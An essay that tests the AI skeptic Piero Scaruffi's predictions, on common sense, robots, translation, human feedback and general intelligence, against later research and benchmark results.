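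If intelligence means learning efficiently, these differences show that machines are not intelligent. ARC Prize defines general intelligence this way, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Atari networks of 2015 fail this test badly, but Astra's results then count in its favour, at least for puzzles on a grid. If intelligence instead means what somebody can do after learning, the number of examples hardly matters, just as people don't think less of a surgeon for having trained for 15 years. Scaruffi's argument depends on the efficiency definition, which supports it much less now than when he wrote.

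### The roundworm

Scaruffi wrote that he would be happy if the computers behind the cat detector could just simulate the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In the 2016 book he calls the worm smarter than the smartest neural network ever built. He gives it 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) in one place and 7,000 in another. Both numbers are defensible, because the 1986 map of its nervous system shows about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons and 2,000 more from neurons to muscles.

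Forty years after that map, simulations of the worm are still incomplete. OpenWorm, an open project begun in 2011, has built models of the neurons and of the swimming body. One of the most complete attempts is BAAIWorm, which a group in Beijing published in December 2024. It joins detailed models of 136 of the neurons to a simulated body in simulated water, and the simulated worm wriggles towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. That is a small part of a real worm's behaviour, which also includes laying eggs, looking for mates, and learning to avoid bacteria that have made it ill.

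The obstacle to simulating the worm is a lack of measurements. A laptop can easily run 302 simple units, but the map of the worm's neurons shows which ones touch without showing how strong most connections are or whether they excite or inhibit. It also omits the chemical signals that spread through the body outside the synapses. The BAAIWorm team had to fit the missing values to recordings from living worms. More computers would not have helped Google much in 2012. The failure is one of neuroscience and is little evidence of how intelligent a machine can be, since people built aircraft long before anybody could simulate a bird.

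The worm shows how much behaviour a tiny network can produce when suited to its surroundings. Whether the worm is "smarter" than a program that plays Go depends on whether finding food and staying alive count as intelligence. Scaruffi seems to think they do, which is reasonable, but he doesn't argue for it.

### Clearing a table

Scaruffi uses "common sense" to mean the vast everyday knowledge that people apply without being told to. He writes that if you ask someone to cook dinner with any high-protein food in the kitchen cabinet, you don't mean the spider on its wall, the children's pet chick or the toddler hiding inside.

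Scaruffi thinks this knowledge is harder to capture than expertise. He writes that it is easy to describe mathematically how a master plays chess and very difficult to describe how a waiter cleans a table. A chess position is a list of pieces and squares, and the rules fit on a page. A waiter has to judge whether a half-full glass is finished, notice the phone under the napkin, and see that the couple in the corner want to be left alone. Nobody has listed all such things, and waiters couldn't, because they do most of them without thinking. AI researchers call this general point Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who made it in the 1980s.

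Scaruffi proposes testing machines with ambiguous sentences, such as asking whether the doll or the box is too big in "The doll will not fit in the box because it is too big." He expected machines to guess and get half of such questions right. Two questions would usually expose them, since a guesser has a one-in-four chance of getting both right. His prediction soon proved wrong. By 2019 a network had answered 90% of a standard set of these questions correctly. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues then built a larger, harder set, chosen to remove word patterns that give away the answer. People score 94% on it, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023.

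Scaruffi also predicted that researchers would have to write a separate program for each of millions of ordinary scenes. One example was a guest leaving a hotel with a suitcase and a janitor leaving with a broken suitcase full of rubbish, which anybody can tell apart. A single model now handles all such scenes when given a description or a photograph. More data and computation made this possible, without the catalogue of everyday facts that he and many others expected it to need.

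Being able to describe an object is different from being able to handle it. In a simulated contest called RoboColiseum, a general-purpose model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Once instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Any such model could have explained in writing what handles are for, but it lacked the habit of using that knowledge unprompted, which is half of Scaruffi's definition. The four general models in the contest beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all did worse than the best specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

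### Who does the work, the machine or its surroundings?

Scaruffi argues that civilization has spent centuries removing the need for common sense. In some countries, he writes, you don't know when the bus will come, what it will cost or even what it will look like. In others, a robot could ride the bus, because it stops at a marked place, takes an exact fare and displays the name of each stop. He concludes that machines have spread because people made their surroundings more orderly, not because AI improved.

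His observation about order is sound, most obviously in factories, but his conclusion is too strong. He predicted that self-driving cars would need roads fitted with devices to direct them at every moment. Waymo has carried paying passengers on ordinary streets without a driver since 2020, first in Phoenix and later in San Francisco. Lane markings, traffic lights and detailed maps help its cars. But the same markings and lights were there for human drivers in 2010, when no car could do this, so the cars have improved.

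The same reasoning gives a fair test for robots: keep the surroundings the same and change the machine. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives its success rates beside those of an earlier model:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
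| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These gains clearly come from better AI. But the robot still fails about half the time at the last task, which is the closest to the work of Scaruffi's waiter.

The model's best-known result comes from a much more orderly setting. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96% success. The brackets can lie at any angle in the bins, but the factory has otherwise fixed in advance what the parts are, where they go and in what order, just as Scaruffi describes. One failure in 25 attempts would be too many if each failure stopped the line. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials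 or how long the robot took, so it is hard to tell how near this is to useful work.

Success rates are lower in less orderly settings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model gets five practice attempts at each task and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes. Five attempts are very few compared with what the Atari networks needed, so the result counts against the claim that machines need thousands of examples. However, most adults would expect to manage nearly all such household tasks without any practice, and the simulation leaves out real-world difficulties such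 as worn joints, wet floors and pets.

Real robots are improving fast from a low level. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, tracks five sets of tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed only for robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

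## How do his claims compare with large language models, and what does he say now?

Language models top Playground's ranking of robot controllers, but they are mainly used for text, and Scaruffi's forecasts were most wrong about language. In the 2016 chapter "Brute-force A.I. doesn't Speak", he wrote that the most illiterate person on the planet understands language better than the most powerful machine. He thought that at the then-current rate of progress it "may take centuries" to build a machine that could discuss the Singularity as he and his friends do. The Singularity is the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and escape human control.

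Scaruffi had some reason to be pessimistic. He thought SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970, was better than some of the digital assistants of 2016. SHRDLU could follow typed orders about coloured blocks and work out which block "it" meant. Once a user had explained that a steeple is a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, the program could say whether there were any steeples. But ChatGPT came out less than six and a half years after Scaruffi finished revising the book. Although he had qualified his forecast with "at the current rate", and the rate changed, the forecast was still off by a very wide margin.

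### Sentences that a machine should get wrong

Translation programs of the time mostly relied on statistics, comparing a text with large collections of human translations and picking the likeliest rendering. Scaruffi complained that they did this without determining whether the text was about cheese or parliamentary elections. He tried one on sentences from his old Italian books and got back "Graham Nash the content of which led nasal harmony".

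He expected even a much better program to fail on sentences about words, such as "'Thou' is an Old English word". Translating every word into Italian makes the sentence false, because "tu" isn't an English word. A translator has to keep "thou", or replace it with an archaic Italian word and call that word Italian.

Another is Ronald Reagan's joke that the nine most terrifying words in English are "I'm from the government and I'm here to help". Scaruffi's literal Italian version, "io lavoro per il governo e sono qui per aiutare", has ten words, so he would change the joke to the ten most terrifying words in Italian. A neater solution is to drop the pronoun "io", as Italian normally does, which leaves nine words.

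The hardest is a paradox that Bertrand Russell published and credited to a librarian, G. G. Berry: "the smallest positive integer number that cannot be described in fewer than fifteen words". There are only so many descriptions shorter than fifteen words, so some whole numbers have none, and one of those numbers must be the smallest. Yet the phrase describes that number in fourteen words. In general, a phrase of L words that mentions the number N is paradoxical only if

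L < N

The English phrase has 14 words, which is fewer than 15. Scaruffi's literal Italian has 16, six in "il numero intero positivo più piccolo" and ten in "che non si possa descrivere in meno di quindici parole", so the contradiction disappears. To restore it, the translator must either change "quindici" (fifteen) to at least "diciassette" (seventeen), which doesn't change the word count, or find a shorter wording.

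Scaruffi predicted that an engineer would read his book and add a few lines of code to handle "thou", which he called the "dumb, brute-force, approach". Google switched to neural translation later in 2016, and a neural network has no list of rules where an engineer could add such lines. But engineers can add training examples, and Scaruffi's sentences have been public for ten years. A model that translates them correctly today may have been trained on the answers, so a fair test would need new sentences of the same kind.

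Machine translation of ordinary text has improved greatly. Tom Kocmi and colleagues, who run an annual translation contest, reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs, though their report's title warns that translation "is not solved yet". Newspapers now publish machine translations. Il Foglio's *Waiting for the AI Tartars* (2026), an Italian article labelled "Translated by AI", retells the plot of a novel and mocks the summer's predictions of doom, all in easy English. The translation is much better than "nasal harmony", though an editor may have tidied it up.

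The Reagan and Russell sentences also require counting, and language models are bad at some kinds of counting because they receive text as tokens rather than letters. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of exercises for chatbots, records that Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted two r's in "strawberry" in 2024 and that DeepSeek R1 correctly counted three in 2025. Counting words is easier than counting letters, but a model that could explain the paradox could still fail Scaruffi's test by miscounting.

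His last test is about conversation. He says a good answer goes beyond the question. Someone who knows that the library is closed will say so when giving directions, and someone who knows that the Indian restaurant at 330 Hayes Street has just shut will ask whether you are looking for it. People do this consistently without being told to. Chatbots readily volunteer information, but they are worse at asking back. In 2025, Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared chatbot logs with conversations between people and found the chatbots about a third as likely to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. The logs came from older systems such as Bing Chat, so current models may do better.

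### "We cloned the human mind"

ChatGPT changed Scaruffi's mind about much of this. In *Generative A.I. in Context* (Scaruffi, 2023), lecture slides from April of that year, he concedes that predicting the next word is enough to produce sentences that "match and surpass human performance". He writes that a mind appears not to be such a special thing. He even says that "we cloned the human mind, but not the human body", and that the body may be the truly hard part to imitate.

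He still explains why it works as "Bigger data + Computational speed". But in the same slides he compares the Transformer to John von Neumann's 1945 design for the general-purpose computer, which suggests that it was an important new idea and not just a product of more data and faster computers. In 2018 he held that every intelligent task needs its own program, but he now notes that GPT-3 is a single model for answering questions, summarising and translating.

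He is much less generous in other slides. He calls deep learning "shallow thinking" about big data, in contrast to the deep thinking about small data that he finds in the humanities. He says a machine can learn to recognise cats in videos, but deep thinking means asking why there are so many cats on the Internet, and he follows that question from the Egyptian cat goddess Bastet to Thomas Edison's 1894 film of boxing cats. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a historian against the image recogniser of 2012 and leaves out the chatbot that the lecture is about.

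He also writes that language models can be dangerous "precisely because they are not intelligent (human-intelligent)". Their makers trained them to speak, not to tell the truth, so they sound right even when they are wrong, and intelligent people can manipulate them.

It is hard to see how a clone of the human mind could also lack human intelligence. Scaruffi may mean that the machines have cloned only our fluency, since he adds that mastering language does not guarantee mastering other cognitive skills. That position is sensible, but it undermines his 2016 tests. He said then that a machine would translate "thou" correctly only when it fully understood the sentence. Passing such a test proves little if fluent language can come without understanding. Otherwise, he has to grant the models some understanding.

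### How much of it is human work?

Scaruffi suspects that much of a chatbot's intelligence belongs to the people behind it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, he writes, is "a euphemism for many people working on 'quality assurance'". OpenAI described the method in March 2022:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many other prompts, and contractors rank them.
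3. A second network learns to give every answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
4. The model learns by trial and error to write answers with high scores.

About 40 contractors did this work. People preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion connection strengths to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times as large. Scaruffi is therefore right that human labour was essential to making the models useful. But this labour can't explain most of what the models learned, because tuning the largest one took less than 2% of the computation used in its original training. People contributed more by writing the text the models were trained on. Scaruffi makes this point too when he says that a user is talking to the equivalent of everyone who ever posted something on the Internet.

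Newer training methods need fewer people to judge answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and supply the reward. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of training alone raised its R1-Zero model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, without human examples of how to reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an AI has since post-trained another model by itself. Post-training is the stage at which OpenAI's contractors worked.

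### A new species

Two years after the slides, Scaruffi had stopped describing AI as a copy of us. In *Coexisting with Artificial Intelligence* (Scaruffi, 2025), he calls it a different kind of intelligence and even a new living species, made of silicon and more similar to bacteria than to animals. The same AI can run on many machines at once, its copies can exchange what they know, and it need never die. (The 2018 edition had prepared the ground: Scaruffi wrote there that bats and migrating animals already have kinds of intelligence that people can't match.)

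In the essay, Scaruffi gives up several of his older objections. He accepts that a pre-trained model may need to see only one banana to recognise the next. He now gives little weight to the complaint that models merely imitate people, since developers could train them on other data. He also compares the human genome to a pre-trained model.

He also changed his mind about whether AI passes the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2023 he said ChatGPT failed because its developers had trained it not to have opinions, and humans are very opinionated. In 2025 he said that current systems pass. That year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in five-minute conversations, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, they did so 36%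 of the time. This difference supports his 2023 objection, though a paragraph of instructions was enough to overcome the problem.

Part of his case for a separate species rests on physical differences, including his mistaken claim that artificial neurons "can only be zero or one". That is true of the switches in a chip, but a unit in a neural network can output any of a large range of values.

He argues too that deep learning is a study of physical systems and not of intelligence, which is why he thinks John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton deserved their 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. A Hopfield network stores patterns as low points of an energy function, and a damaged pattern slides down to a stored one. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that the Transformer's attention step does much the same. Given a cue q and stored patterns x₁ to xₙ, it returns an average of the patterns in which xᵢ has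 a weight proportional to

e^(β q·xᵢ)

where β controls how strongly the closest match dominates. The mathematics is sound, but Scaruffi's conclusion doesn't follow. Recalling a whole from a part is something minds do, and physics can describe brains as well.

His most interesting claim is that AI moves further from human intelligence with every success, because developers follow what works. The evidence is mixed. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021 that the better a network predicted the next word, the better its internal activity matched recordings of people's brain activity as they read or listened. But as Scaruffi would expect, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that the largest models were worse than smaller ones at predicting how long people take to read each word, apparently because they had memorised so much text.

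### Photographs, chess and the weather

At one point the essay describes AI as becoming "super-intelligent". Later Scaruffi says he doesn't see this happening and that the models are just very good at writing fluent English. As evidence, he cites things he believed no AI could do.

One was to rotate any of his holiday photographs that were upside down or sideways, and rename them all in date order. The renaming was already possible, because ChatGPT had been able to write and run small programs on a user's files since 2023. His point about rotating them was stronger. Tianyi Niu and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could usually recognise a picture that was the right way up, but none could reliably tell a quarter turn clockwise from a quarter turn anticlockwise. Office chores in general have become much more feasible since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored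 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

He also wrote that language models play chess like beginners. Many chatbots did, but Mathieu Acher had estimated in 2023 that one OpenAI model played at a rating of about 1,750, the level of a decent club player, though it occasionally made illegal moves.

His claim that no AI had improved weather forecasting was wrong. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The European weather centre began using its own neural network for daily forecasts in February 2025.

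### Is it general?

In the 2018 edition, Scaruffi expected AI research to keep producing smarter devices that were "fundamentally not 'intelligent' the way humans are", and he saw no sign of general intelligence in them. The strongest evidence against him is that a single model can now do many different kinds of tasks.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics research, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which also mastered the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, got 49 right for less than $3 each on average. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. A search engine could not have found the answers, because nobody had published them. Still, the agents did almost as well without web search or background papers, which suggests that they had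 memorised much of the literature. Scaruffi's emphasis on data is therefore still relevant, though the models clearly do more than look things up.

Large language models do less well when a grader checks the argument as well as the final answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested five models on 63 derivations of published physics results and on 43 problems that changed the theoretical conditions. Each model fully solved 31 to 43 of the derivations and 8 to 32 of the changed problems. Tools helped most of the models with the changed problems, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained.

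Whole jobs are harder still. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Even after this sixfold rise, the best system failed about five of every six projects.

AI also struggles to learn from experience, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which introduces a test based on a complex board game. Scaruffi described this weakness in his 2023 slides, writing that brains develop as we live, while a language model does almost all its learning before anyone uses it.

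AI systems now translate, program, solve puzzles they have never seen and do research-level physics, so "nothing like general intelligence" is no longer a fair description of them. Their abilities are general but uneven, and an employer would still quickly notice the gaps.

### At best our equals?

Scaruffi makes a stronger prediction in his 2023 slides. He argues that GPT inherits human weaknesses because it learns from humans, so such AIs are "not superior but (at best) equal to us".

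The reasoning fails even for pure imitation. A language model gives each possible next step a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the "temperature" that Scaruffi explains in the same slides. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring step. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues used a low temperature with a network trained only on the chess games of weak players, rated 1,000 at most. It played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the move that most of them would favour is often better than the move any one of them would make. When a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, training can also reward solutions that no human has written.

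Mathematics is the clearest case against Scaruffi. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and according to OpenAI it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. Hardly anyone could match that score, because the test draws on many branches of mathematics and few mathematicians know more than one or two of them well. Scaruffi could fairly answer that people deserve part of the credit for the open problems, since OpenAI says only that the model helped to solve them.

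Models are much weaker at open-ended research, where nothing can check the work as exactly. Researchers who had agents carry out AI research in July 2026 found that the agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts. A second model, running on different software, failed in the same ways. Chandra and colleagues likewise point to the lack of breakthroughs led by AI agents in theoretical physics, despite the agents' skill at calculation.
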